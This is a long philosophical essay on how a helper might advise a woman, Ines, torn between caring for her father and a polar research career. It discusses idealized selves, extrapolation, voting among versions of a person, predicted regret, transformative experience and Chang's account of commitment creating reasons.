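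The helper could also limit itself to changes that both ideals favor. Ines would presumably like to be braver and less worried about others' opinions, whichever life she leads. Making only those changes would not assume which ideal is right, and it might remove a fear that was distorting her choice. But a braver Ines could still hold both ideals. The size of each change also matters, since courage may be more useful on the ice than at home. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay recommends small steps, each of which the person trusts to guide the next, but warns that even simple steps can shift the balance between their conflicting desires.

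### Many equally good versions of one person

The helper now has many versions of Ines, which differ in the order of their experiences and in how the helper balanced her two wishes. Sobel raised a related problem for advisers, which Muehlhauser and crazy88 call "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so her fully informed self at 35 may give different advice from her fully informed self at 60.

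Horne illustrates the problem with an agent called Greenie, who values health, close relationships and, above all, the environment. Greenie's ideal selves include a conservationist, a climate scientist and a banker who invests in green technology. They also include an eco-terrorist who finds blowing up power stations meaningful and enjoys the companionship. All are well informed and coherent, and some would find the others repulsive.

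A helper could look for the most ideal version, perhaps the one with the simplest or most elegant set of values. Horne replies that if elegance is part of what makes a self ideal, every ideal self already has it, and that if it isn't, the helper has brought in a value from outside. Choosing the version closest to the actual person doesn't work either. It is unclear whether to measure closeness by the number of values the version keeps, by their strength, or by how long the person has held them. And if the actual person's judgment were good enough to set the standard, there would have been little need to idealize it. Ines's two leading candidates might be equally close, since each would keep one of her ideals and give up the other.

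Horne's own solution lets the actual person choose which ideal self to trust, as one appoints a trustee. This respects the person's freedom, and Horne notes its similarity to Chang's views. But he acknowledges that it settles what someone should do only if they would make a definite choice when shown all their ideal selves. If Ines were shown herself as a devoted daughter and as a great glaciologist, she might be as torn as she was at the start.

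Carlsmith attributes the problem to a mistaken picture of how people store their values. He imagines a robot with a slot in its program that reads "maximize paperclips". Anyone could learn what this robot values by reading the slot, without extrapolating. People have no such slot, only a messy mix of beliefs, habits and wishes, and there may be several good ways to sort it out. He still thinks idealized selves can agree on a good deal. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. Nearly every version of Ines might likewise reject a life in which she coasts on old results and also doesn't call her father.

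### The case for an answer to discover

Realists about value think that one life can be better than another whatever anyone's attitude to it, so disagreement between versions of Ines would not trouble them. A room still has a temperature when two thermometers give different readings. On this view, the order of Ines's experiences is a source of error, which a good extrapolation would cancel out.

People's attitudes to their own ideals support this view to some extent. Buss says in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency* that adopting an ideal means assuming that it really is a good way to be. Ines doesn't think that being there for her father is good only because she happened to spend a winter with him. But even if both of her ideals are good ways to be, it doesn't follow that one is better than the other.

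David Enoch gave realists a stronger argument in 2005, quoted by a commenter on gwern's post. Checking the batteries in your watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right and the batteries wouldn't matter. Similarly, giving Ines more knowledge and better reasoning makes sense if there is an independent fact about which life is better. If her reactions determine which life is better, it's harder to explain why her improved reactions should count and her present ones shouldn't. Someone who rejects realism can say that improvement still prevents practical errors, such as drinking petrol. That explains why the helper should correct her false beliefs, but not why the helper should give her more empathy or a calmer temper.

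A non-realist can also expect an answer if all reasonable ways of extrapolating a person would give the same result. Stephen Campbell, one of the philosophers in gwern's survey, hopes that well-informed advisers would eventually agree. Carlsmith grants that this might happen and says it would be convenient.

Whether Ines's versions would converge depends on how experiences affect a person. If she averages her experiences, as a scientist averages measurements, their order will matter less as she has more of them. If each experience changes how she takes in the next, more experiences can move her versions further apart. In the example, one more winter and one more season on the ice, in either order, would move the version at 0.52 to 0.54 and the version at 0.48 to 0.46.

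Yudkowsky thinks that if an extrapolation finds no agreement at all, the designer has probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. An extrapolation that couldn't even establish that people want to stay alive would be suspicious. But he doesn't expect agreement on everything, and thinks a machine should leave matters such as pizza toppings alone. His argument gives a reason to expect that Ines's versions would agree about a lot, such as not wanting her father to suffer, but it doesn't show that they would agree about which life is better.

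### Reading 1,000 runs

Suppose the helper runs the extrapolation 1,000 times. The runs differ in chance events and the order of experiences, and each ends with a version of Ines saying which life she prefers. Of these versions, 540 prefer the family life and 460 the research life.

This split is probably not due to chance. If each version were equally likely to prefer either life, a split at least this uneven would come up only about once in eighty attempts. So the extrapolation seems to favor the family life slightly. Running it a million times might show that the true figure is 54.1%, but the versions would disagree just as much, and this wouldn't show that the family life is better. A commenter on gwern's post suggests that when some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, it is reasonable to suppose that neither is better. Another possible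 explanation is that the family life is a little better and the versions are bad at recognizing it.

The helper could use the parliament that Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest, in which versions of a person from different times and developmental paths vote and make trades. Their idea was inspired by a proposal of Nick Bostrom's. In the comments, Yudkowsky calls Bostrom's parliament the best model yet offered for the problem of too many voices. Another commenter asks why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when it isn't accepted as the final answer to conflicts between people.

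The voting rule also affects the result. Horne discusses the Borda count, in which each voter gives no points to their last choice, one point to the next, and so on up. With two lives on the ballot, the family life wins by 540 to 460. If we add a third option, the same research post without the technician, every version ranks it below the post with the technician.

| Option | Points from the 540 who favor family | Points from the 460 who favor research | Total |
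|---|---|---|---|
| Family life | 1,080 | 0 | 1,080 |
| Research with a technician | 540 | 920 | 1,460 |
| Research without a technician | 0 | 460 | 460 |

The research life with a technician now wins easily, although no version has changed its mind. Other rules avoid this particular problem, but the helper would have to choose among them, and the split of 540 to 460 doesn't indicate which one.

The total can also hide a strong effect of order. Suppose 80% of versions prefer the family life when the case for it comes first, but only 20% do when the case for research comes first. A helper who happened to put the family first in 567 of the 1,000 runs would find about 540 versions preferring the family life and 460 preferring research. Nearly all of that lead would come from how often the helper put the family first. So the helper should count the runs for each order separately and, if the majority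 changes with the order, should not report the total as Ines's preference.

Yudkowsky gives similar advice about someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. If the answer varies wildly with how one explains this to them, he suggests falling back on something simpler, such as whichever pizza they would pick from all three. With pizza, a simple fallback is good enough. If Ines's preference flips depending on which argument she hears last, she learns something useful about how easily she can be swayed, but she gets no reason to favor either life.

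Even a more lopsided result, such as 970 to 30 in favor of the family life, could be weak evidence that this life is better, because the runs all start from Ines and so aren't independent. If 1,000 independent judges each had only a 55% chance of identifying the better life, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time. But anything in Ines's character that pulls her toward one life can pull almost every version of her the same way, so nearly all of them could make the same mistake.

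Suppose Ines hates leaving people, so when a run lets her choose, she nearly always spends the winter with her father before she goes to the ice. In 970 runs she spends the winter with him first and ends with a weight of 0.52 on closeness. In the other 30 she goes to the ice first and ends with 0.48. Both weights are permissible, so her lives are still on a par. The 970 versions prefer the family life by only 5.6 to 5.4, and none of them would be making a mistake if she preferred research. If 97% of permissible orderings ranked the family life higher, Hájek and Rabinowicz would call it almost better. A preference in 97% of runs is different, because the runs can all fall in a small part of the permissible range.

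The helper can test for this by making the ice come first in every run. If most versions then prefer research, the order caused the original result. If most still prefer the family life, the order didn't cause it, but her temperament may have. For example, if Ines starts with a weight of 0.55, she ends at 0.57 whichever experience comes first, so every run would favor the family life, even though weights below 0.5 are still permissible.

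Some of her temperament affects which life is better for her. If she would be miserable without company, a good extrapolation would give the research life a lower score. Other traits can decide the outcome without affecting how good either life would be. She may dread telling her father that she is leaving, or find it hard to disappoint people in the room. An ideal is often a wish to overcome traits like these. The helper could reduce her dread and run the extrapolation again, but it might then wonder whether to reduce her restlessness too. It would again have to decide which parts of her should control the others.

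Someone who thinks that Ines's good is simply whatever her informed selves want could reply that her temperament is part of who she is, and that a split of 970 to 30 nearly settles the matter. Carlsmith disagrees. He describes a friend who was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self even if every way of idealizing him led to it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Ines could likewise believe the forecast and still think that the 970 versions had given in to the part of her that she most wanted to outgrow.

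The result is still some evidence. If the research life were clearly better for Ines, and her informed versions were any good at judging, it would be surprising for 970 of them to miss it. Their reasons would be more useful than their number. If most of them mention, for instance, that her friend from school is lonelier than she lets on, Ines can find out now whether that is true. It would matter just as much if only one version had noticed.

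## Asking which choice the later self would approve

The versions of Ines in those runs gave their preferences after one winter at home and one season on the ice. A helper could look further ahead and predict which life she would approve of after ten years of living it. Yudkowsky applies a similar test to Fred, who would later wish he had chosen the box with the diamond.

This works for Fred because he wants a diamond both before and after he chooses, whichever box he opens. Both later Freds judge by the same standard, so they agree. Ines's choice is likely to change her standard. After ten years near her father, she may think a life on the ice would have missed what matters most, but if she spends those years on the ice, she may think she would have wasted her ability at home.

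In *What Will Be Best for Me?*, Baumann (2018) calls such decisions self-confirming. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. She will come to prefer being a mother if she has one and being childless if she doesn't. She can't side with the later self who is closer to who she is now, because deciding either way will itself make one of them seem closer. Baumann also sets aside her present preferences, because he thinks she is choosing on behalf of her future self. That reasoning doesn't fit Ines's case, because she is asking what kind of person to be, which Baumann treats as a separate question.

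### Four patterns of approval

If a helper predicts how each later Ines would feel about her own path, it can get four results.

| Who approves of her own path? | What Ines may conclude |
|---|---|
| Both later selves | She could live with either choice, but approval favors neither |
| Neither later self | Approval favors neither, and she should look at the reasons for regret and at other options |
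| Only the one who chose family | There is some evidence for the family life |
| Only the one who chose research | There is some evidence for the research life |

A choice can be easy even if the person would later approve of either option. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits two weeks, there is no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having them to having any other, including the healthy one she would have had by waiting. She would approve of either decision afterwards, yet she should obviously wait.

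Pettigrew also describes someone who would regret either decision. Cheragh has had a novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would fall short of them, so she would wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. Yudkowsky would call this muddle. Cheragh has to ask which standards are better to know which regret to take seriously, and she can't learn that from the regrets themselves. If Ines's later self would regret whichever path she took, Ines would have a reason to reconsider the moderate life of some research and frequent visits.

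The later self's approval is more useful when it favors only one of the choices. Baumann says that joining the French Foreign Legion would make him miserable, while continuing his civilian life would be fine. He accepts that this comparison makes sense. Ines's case is similar if she would be glad to have stayed and sorry to have gone. The helper should still check where the gladness comes from, since Yudkowsky wouldn't count an addict's enthusiasm for heroin as a reason to supply it.

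Yudkowsky also gives predicted regret more weight than predicted approval. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He was discussing what a machine should do for all of humanity, but the advice also seems sensible for one person whose later selves are hard to predict.

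### Choices that change the chooser

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Friends who have accepted his offer love their new lives and are sure that you would too. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will care about different things. Your friends' enthusiasm may itself result from having become vampires. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes your core preferences. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Someone who wants to base that decision on what parenthood would be like for them can't find that out beforehand.

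Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, objects that people can imagine parenthood, and that even if they couldn't, they could rely on what parents tell them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replies that someone with enough similar experience may already have gone through the transformation. She adds that anyone else who relies on testimony is using values other people have assigned, and so isn't choosing authentically. Paul's reply explains why Ines might not want to decide by asking older glaciologists, but it doesn't show that she can't learn from them.

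Harman discusses a better reason for caution about testimony, as an objection to her own view. Parents are glad that their children exist, and they may mistake this for evidence that having children was the better choice. An older glaciologist can likewise reasonably be glad of her discoveries and the friends she made on the ice, even if she would have had a better life at home.

Paul suggests choosing a transformative experience in order to discover who you will become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't help someone whose options are both transformative. Ines would discover a new self whichever option she chose.

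The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised a related problem in the 1980s. In *Opting*, she discusses decisions that transform a person's beliefs and values, that they can't take back, and that they recognize as momentous when they make them. They also continue to compare the life they chose with the option they rejected. This could distort Ines's later judgment, because she would only be imagining the career she gave up, and would leave out the expeditions that failed.

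On the usual account, a rational person chooses whatever best satisfies their desires, given their beliefs. Ines can do this only with the beliefs and desires she has now, although she will later judge by different ones. Decision theorists have rules for updating beliefs and values over time, but Ullmann-Margalit replies that those rules assume only a few changes, whose effects on the rest of a person's outlook can be calculated. A big decision changes too much at once, more like the moment when the figure and the background in a picture trade places.

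A helper with a detailed enough model of Ines might be able to predict even that. It could then tell her what each life would be like and what she would come to value, which would answer much of Paul's worry and Ullmann-Margalit's. But Ines would still have two possible later selves with different standards. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. His later self was pleased to have preferences that his earlier self had not wanted to acquire. Before deciding whether he chose well, Ullmann-Margalit asks who is posing the question, who is answering it, and on whose behalf.

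Ullmann-Margalit advises dividing a big decision into small, reversible steps where possible. Someone offered a professorship abroad might first teach there for a term. Ines could go to the ice for one season and then come home to decide. But each step can change the person who decides on the next. Ullmann-Margalit quotes psychologists who found that people can become locked into a career or a marriage through a series of small decisions, without ever making a definite decision to enter it. Before the first season, Ines would be wise to write down what would count as a reason to stop.

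### Giving later selves a say

Some philosophers think a prudent person can take account of changing preferences without simply trusting whichever later self approves of the choice. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. He concludes that how you would feel about a life if you didn't lead it is irrelevant to what you prudently ought to do. So if Ines went to the ice and came to look down on the family life, her contempt wouldn't count against that life, because only how she would feel about it while living it would matter.

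Ines then has to compare how strongly each later self would favor her own life. Baumann objects that degrees of satisfaction depend on the options a person has in mind. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 0.78 on a scale where 1 is the best option she knows of. She then hears of something better, and her score falls to 0.58, although her life is no worse. Comparing such scores between two later selves, who would know of different options, is like calling Jill a better athlete than Jo because Jill came second in the high jump and Jo came third in the marathon. Bykvist's defenders can reply that rough comparisons are sometimes enough, as Baumann's example of the Foreign Legion suggests. But if Ines would be content on either path, she needs a finer comparison.

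Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of all of a person's selves. In the example with two scores for each life, suppose Ines now gives closeness a weight of 0.5, so each life scores 5.5. Ten years with her family would raise that weight to 0.6, and her later self would give the family life 6.0. Ten years of research would lower it to 0.3, and her later self would give the research life 6.5. If her present and later selves count equally, the family life averages 5.75 and the research life averages 6.0.

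The research life wins here only because it would change Ines more. It would even move her to a weight below 0.4, which she now thinks would be a mistake. Pettigrew's method lets some selves count for less, so a helper could reduce that later self's influence, but the helper would need some other way of knowing that her standards had gone wrong.

Paul objects that this method treats a person's later selves like other people whose votes one has to count. One of Pettigrew's cases suggests a reply. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will give him a £6,000 trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then. If only his present values counted, he would have a good reason to pay. Paying seems foolish, so his later values should have some weight, whether or not weighing them is like counting another person's vote.

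### Levitt's coin toss

*Heads or Tails* (2020), by the economist Steven Levitt, describes a website where people struggling with a major decision could toss a virtual coin. Over about a year from January 2013, the site produced 22,511 usable tosses on questions such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or get a tattoo. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant keeping things as they were. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

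On important questions, people whose coin came up for a change were 11 percentage points more likely to report having made one. At six months, the two groups' happiness differed by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Since chance decided who got which instruction, Levitt could divide this difference by the difference in how many people changed, which attributes all of it to the roughly one person in nine whom the coin swayed. He estimated that making an important change raised happiness by about 2.2 points, with a standard error of 0.65.

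Approval followed a different pattern from happiness. At two months, making an important change had no clear effect on how happy people were, but it raised their answers on whether they had decided correctly by 0.46, where 0 meant wrong and 1 meant right. For less important decisions, the rise was 0.29, and Levitt found no gain in happiness at either survey. Across all questions, believing at two months that one had decided correctly had a correlation of only 0.10 with happiness at six months. Happiness depends on much besides one decision, so a strong link would be surprising. Still, a helper that could predict Ines's approval could not tell from that alone how happy she would be.

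Most people also said they would decide the same way again. On important questions, their answers averaged 0.89 out of 1 across those who had made a change and those who hadn't. This fits the idea that people often approve of their choice whether or not they made a change, although those who did approved more.

The study has several limitations. Many participants were fans of Levitt's popular books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Participants completed only 8,159 surveys at six months, and those who had obeyed the coin may have been more willing to respond. Estimates for single questions were also very imprecise. For quitting a job, the estimated gain was 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3.

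In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends choosing change whenever you can't decide. That rule doesn't help Ines, because either ideal would be a change from her present mixture of the two. Levitt's main analysis also excluded people choosing between two new options, such as two colleges, and its six-month follow-up is a short time for someone to become a different person.

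### Whether choosing makes people like what they chose

Levitt's participants may have approved of their decisions partly because they had made them. Psychologists have studied this possibility since 1956, when Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the products again. The women tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower.

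In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that people's ratings of two options can move apart after they choose between them, even if choosing doesn't change their preferences. Suppose someone's true rating of a toaster is 7 and of a lamp is 5, but her first ratings are slightly off and she gives both a 6. She will probably choose the toaster, because she likes it more. If her next ratings are accurate, the toaster rises to 7 and the lamp falls to 5. The choice seems to have pushed them apart, but she preferred the toaster all along. Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate art prints twice before choosing between them. The prints people later chose had already tended to rise between the two ratings.

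Later experiments corrected for this. Some measure how much ratings change when people choose between two rounds of rating, then subtract the change when people choose after both rounds. Tali Sharot and colleagues instead led people to believe they were choosing between two hidden holiday destinations. A blind choice can't reveal a preference, but people still rated a destination higher once they thought they had picked it. They didn't when a computer had picked it for them. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoided the problem Chen and Risen identified and found that choosing does change preferences, by about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

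Most of these experiments involved small things like snacks, pictures and holidays, so they can't show how much choosing a life changes what someone values. But when two options are close, a small effect is enough. If choosing either life added 0.2 to Ines's score for it, she would prefer the family life by 5.7 to 5.5 after choosing it, and the research life by the same margin after choosing that. (Such a shift in taste simply happens to a person, unlike commitment in Chang's sense, which is something a person does.)

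### Talking to a simulated future self

In *Future You* (2024), Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 344 people, mostly aged 18 to 30, and had some of them chat with an AI simulation of themselves at 60. The system invented a life story from their answers about their goals and showed them an aged photograph of themselves. After a short conversation, people reported feeling less anxious and more connected to their future selves.

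*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Ines's problem. The researchers asked 192 young adults about a decision they faced between two options. Some then talked with a simulated self, thirty years older, who had taken one of the options, and others talked with two, one for each option. Those who talked with one future self tended to shift toward the option it had taken, while those who talked with both shifted in different directions, some toward one option and some toward the other.

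Neither study could check whether the simulations resembled the people the participants would become. A model that starts from someone's stated goals and describes a life in which they achieved them will tend to produce a contented older person, whichever path they took. If Ines talked only with the simulated glaciologist, she might hear her approve and leave for the ice, even though the simulated daughter would have approved of staying just as readily. A helper that uses such simulations should at least let her talk with both.

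### When approval is evidence

Ines's approval of a life is evidence that it is better only if she would be less likely to approve of it if it were worse. Suppose one life is better and she initially thinks each is equally likely to be that one. If she chose the family life and it was the better one, she would have a 95% chance of approving of it later. If it was the worse one, she would still have a 90% chance, because she would have grown used to it and come to love what was in it. A reliable prediction that she would approve should raise her confidence that the family life is better only from 50% to about 51%.

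A prediction of regret would be much more informative than a prediction of approval. She would have a 5% chance of regretting the family life if it was better and a 10% chance if it was worse, so her confidence that it is better should fall to about 33%. This is a reason to pay more attention to regret, as Yudkowsky advises, when people tend to approve of whatever they have chosen. Regret would not be more informative if one of the lives made people regretful whether or not it was better, as writing a novel would do to Cheragh.

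The cause of the approval matters too. Pettigrew's Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She values self-direction too much to enjoy police work now, but she expects the job to make her value conformity more. It would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her today. Her later contentment would show mainly that the job had changed her. But if Ines came to approve of the research life because she learned that her father had always preferred her letters to her visits, her approval would rest on a fact she could check before leaving.

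The helper can also ask each later self what she lost by her choice, since there she has less reason to make her decision look good. Suppose the glaciologist is glad she went but thinks missing her father's last years was worse than she had expected. If the daughter, who was there for those years, also thinks they mattered more than she had expected, the two agree despite their different standards, as both later Freds agree about the diamond. Ines would then have a good reason to give those years more weight than she does now, though that may not settle which life to choose.

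## How committing to one ideal may create a reason for it

Ten years near her father would change Ines's standards even if she didn't intend it. Choosing might also change her directly. An abstract in Chang's *Selected Publications* distinguishes choices where a later event transforms you, as in Paul's vampire example, from choices where the choosing itself transforms you. If Ines can change herself by choosing, she may be able to settle a choice that no prediction of her later feelings could.

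### What happens when someone commits

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, distinguishes reasons by their source. Given reasons hold whatever anyone wills. For example, Ines has a given reason not to cause needless suffering, and another to visit her father, who enjoys her company. A will-based reason exists because someone has put her will behind it. Chang holds that people have reasons of both kinds. Her view is called hybrid voluntarism because voluntarists trace reasons to the will, and she traces only some of them to it.

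Suppose Ines is right that her two lives are on a par. Her given reasons then don't settle which to choose, but she can put herself behind one life, or behind some feature of it, such as her father's need for company. According to Chang, doing so makes his need a will-based reason for her. *Hard Choices* counts reasons by their source as well as their content, so the same fact can also give her a given reason. Once she adds the new reason to the rest, she may have most reason to live by the ideal of the family life, even though she did not before.

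In Chang's main example, you have been casually seeing Harry, who is now in hospital, heavily sedated. His bedpan is full and no nurses are in sight, but you assume they will get to it eventually. If you had committed to Harry, the full bedpan might strike you as a reason to empty it yourself. Chang's explanation is that you would have willed his interests to be reasons for you. She compares this to giving a word a meaning. A teacher who wants a word for papers that are clear, interesting and insightful can start calling them "glig", and from then on the word means that for her.

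Chang argues that if committing gives people reasons, the commitment itself must be their source. Other actions can give someone a reason only because of an existing principle. If you punch someone, for example, you acquire a reason to make amends because a moral principle already requires amends from anyone who throws a punch. Chang says commitment is different because someone who commits is trying to create a reason. If nobody could create reasons and a principle instead gave her one for trying, she could try only by falsely assuming that she could succeed, which a clear-headed person wouldn't do. In *Do We Have Normative Powers* (2020), Chang adds that social practices, human interests and values can't explain the power to create reasons either, and looks for an explanation in metaphysics.

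All this assumes that commitment gives a person reasons they would otherwise lack, which is easier to accept in the case of Harry than in the case of Ines's father. After 33 years as his daughter, Ines already has strong reasons to help him pour his tea. Samuel Scheffler explains such reasons by the value of the relationship and the attitudes of the people in it, and Chang accepts that this is probably right for many of them. To apply her account to Ines, Chang needs a further reason that favors a whole life near Ines's father and that neither the relationship nor Ines's love for him supplies.

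### Wanting, deciding, planning, promising and drifting

Ines wants to see the ice again. She can't decide to want this, any more than she can decide to believe that two and two make five, but she can decide to commit to it. She can also commit to something she doesn't want to do. Chang mentions a bachelor who doesn't want to look after a dead relative's child but might still commit to raising it as his own. Ines could likewise be committed to her father on an evening when she would rather be elsewhere.

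Committing to the family life isn't the same as believing that it is better. Suppose a duplicate of Ines had the same father, the same data and the same doubts. If the evidence doesn't show which life is better, both women should withhold judgment. Yet one could reasonably commit to her father while the other did not.

If Ines decides to move into the flat in her father's street in September, it would be inconsistent of her to do nothing about the lease, but her decision doesn't make moving a good idea. Similarly, intending to cut off your thumb gives you no reason to do it. A commitment also needn't include a particular plan. Ines could commit herself to her father before knowing where she would live.

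Ines might instead adopt a general policy of treating her father's needs as reasons whenever she considers a trip. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls something like this a self-governing policy, and Chang thinks it comes closer to commitment than the other candidates. But she objects that if his needs didn't already give Ines a reason to stay, the policy would have her pretend they did, and if they did, she had that reason without the policy.

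Unlike a commitment, a promise requires someone to receive it. If Ines promises to be home by winter and her father arranges his care around that, she owes it to him to come. She could sincerely make that promise without committing to him, just as she could promise to meet a colleague for lunch without committing to the colleague. She could also commit to him while alone in a tent on the ice, and he might never hear of it.

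Finally, Ines might drift into the family life. She would still take the flat on purpose and for reasons, perhaps because it was the easiest option or would please her father, but she would not have put herself behind any of them. *Hard Choices* treats drifting as no less rational than committing, since neither goes against her given reasons. She could live in the flat just as she would if she had committed, but she would have no will-based reason to be there.

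It may be hard for Ines to tell which she has done, because people can commit without deciding to and discover it only later. In Marshall's interview *the existentialist of hard choices*, Chang suggests paying attention to how things strike you. Dirty socks on an acquaintance's floor are none of your business, but in a home you share with someone you love, they may seem to give you a reason to pick them up. If Ines feels that her father's unopened letters are hers to deal with, she may have committed to him. But guilt, habit or affection could make her feel the same way, and Chang insists that a commitment is none of these.

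### Commitment in the weights model

In the example with two scores for each life, suppose that Ines's commitment to her father makes it a mistake for her to give closeness a weight below 0.52. The range of permissible weights then narrows from between 0.4 and 0.6 to between 0.52 and 0.6. The family life scores higher throughout this range, by 5.6 to 5.4 at the bottom and 6 to 5 at the top, so it is now better for her. The two lives would still be on a par for a duplicate of Ines who had not committed.

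The same narrowing has different effects if the research life is better than the one Ines is considering. In the table, the family life is unchanged and the research life has a higher score for discovery.

| Research life's discovery score | Before she commits (weights 0.4 to 0.6) | After she commits to her father (weights 0.52 to 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On a par | Family life better |
| 8.5, with a technician | On a par | Still on a par, but the family life wins at 95% of weights |
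| 11 | Research life better, by 0.2 to 2.8 | Research life better, by 0.2 to 1.24 |

The last row shows a limit that Chang puts on commitment. She imagines that Harry asks for your kidney when you are a cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine, and the anesthetic would dull your creativity. You have most reason to refuse, though there is no exact fact about how much stronger your reasons for refusing are. Committing to Harry can reduce the gap between your reasons, but it can't reverse the result. Narrowing the range of weights has the same limit, because a life that ranks first at every weight in the original range also ranks first at every weight in the narrower range.

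We can also picture a new reason as extra points for the family life. The family life would need more than one extra point to win at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. With half a point, Ines would have another reason to go home but still not most reason. With 1.2 points, the family life would win at all of these weights, but the research life with a discovery score of 11 would also lose its lead at some of them, which Chang rules out. This picture therefore needs a separate rule to protect given reasons.

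Both pictures leave open how strong a commitment has to be to settle a choice. Chang says only that a will-based reason *may* give someone most reason to choose an option. If a small improvement can't settle a choice between options on a par, a weak commitment presumably can't either. The figure of 0.52 is high enough to settle Ines's choice, but Chang's account gives no way to derive it.

### Sartre's student and Taylor's objection

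The idea that choosing can settle what reasons could not comes partly from Sartre. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, the student with the elderly mother wants to avenge his older brother, whom the Germans killed in 1940. His mother lives apart from his father, who is inclined to collaborate, and the student is her only consolation. If he stays, he will certainly help her. If he leaves to fight, he might end up stuck in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in an office.

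Sartre finds that none of the usual sources of guidance helps. Christians should love their neighbors, but both the mother and the other fighters are neighbors. Kant forbids treating people merely as means, but the student would have to treat either his mother or the fighters that way. He can't go by how much he loves his mother, because only staying with her would show that he loved her enough. Asking for advice doesn't help either, because he would choose an adviser whose answer he could already guess. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose, which meant that he had to invent.

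On this view, no prior values guide the student. In *3 Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang reads the existentialists as denying that there are any reasons before a choice. On her reading, they can speak of reasons afterward, but only as a convenient way to describe what someone freely chose. She told Marshall that Sartre was right that a person can settle some choices by an act of will, but that the person does so among values that already exist. For example, Ines didn't invent the value of comforting her father or of understanding ice sheets.

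The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor used the student's case against Sartre in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977). Taylor argues that the student is torn because his mother and his country both have a claim on him that he didn't create by choosing it. If he had created these claims, he could escape the dilemma by declaring that one of them no longer held. He could also give himself an agonizing dilemma about whether to go out for ice cream. Taylor doubts that a choice made without any prior values is a choice at all. The student either weighs the two claims, relying on values he didn't invent, or just goes one way or the other without weighing anything.

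This is a strong objection to Sartre, and Chang avoids most of it because she accepts given reasons. But Taylor's point about escaping the dilemma returns in a milder form. Ines can't cancel her father's claim on her, yet on Chang's view she could end her hard choice this afternoon by committing to him. It is then unclear why she has found it so hard. In a 2024 abstract in her *Selected Publications*, Chang answers that the difficulty is one of will. She thinks it is hard to put yourself behind an option and so make it true that you have most reason to take it. Sergio Tenenbaum, whom she is answering, locates the difficulty in deliberation. He thinks people have to specify their options and aims in a way that satisfies certain demands of rationality, in easy choices as well as hard ones.

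Taylor's own view is closer to Tenenbaum's. He thinks people try to put into words what matters to them and can do this well or badly. If Ines spends months asking what being "always there" demands, she seems to be looking for an answer she could get wrong. Chang can agree, and say that commitment comes in only once more searching can't answer the question. But Ines may have no clear sign that she has reached that point. If she commits because she is tired of looking, she may use her will to settle a question that another month of thought would have answered.

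### Raz's smaller role for the will

Raz thinks people use the will only to choose among options that reasons have already made eligible, and they don't have to make one option better before choosing it. Chang counts him among the philosophers who think being rational means recognizing and responding to reasons. She calls this the Passivist View because it gives people no part in creating their reasons.

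Chang gave Marshall the example of his own Saturday afternoons, which he spends interviewing philosophers. It is hard to believe that he had most reason to do this before he committed to it, since he could also have gone for walks, learned the piano or worked in a soup kitchen. But his choice doesn't seem as arbitrary as a coin toss. Chang thinks that by putting himself behind the interviews, he makes them what he has most reason to do, which is why they feel that way to him.

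That feeling has other possible explanations. In the experiments on choice and preference, people came to like things more after choosing them, so Marshall could feel that he had most reason to do interviews even if he had created no reason. Raz offers another explanation in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he argues that people who adopt goals gain new ways of succeeding and failing. If Ines builds her life around her father and then neglects him, part of her own life will have gone badly. She would have a reason to look after him that she lacked before, but it would come from the value of what she was pursuing.

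Raz and Chang would agree about most of what Ines should do ten years after her choice. They differ more about the moment she chooses. Chang thinks Ines can make the family life the one she has most reason to live by committing to it, even before she acts on that commitment. Raz thinks it remains one of two good lives, which is all she needs to choose it. His view is simpler, but it doesn't let her say that going home was what she had most reason to do, as she may have hoped.

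### Whether such reasons come too cheaply

Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone seems to create a reason from a state of mind alone. Chang herself objects to bootstrapping from intentions, as in the example of the thumb, so critics can ask why willing should be any better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a related worry about the Kantian view that all practical reasons come from the will. On that view, a Mafioso could give himself most reason to shoot a rival in the kneecaps by willing it.

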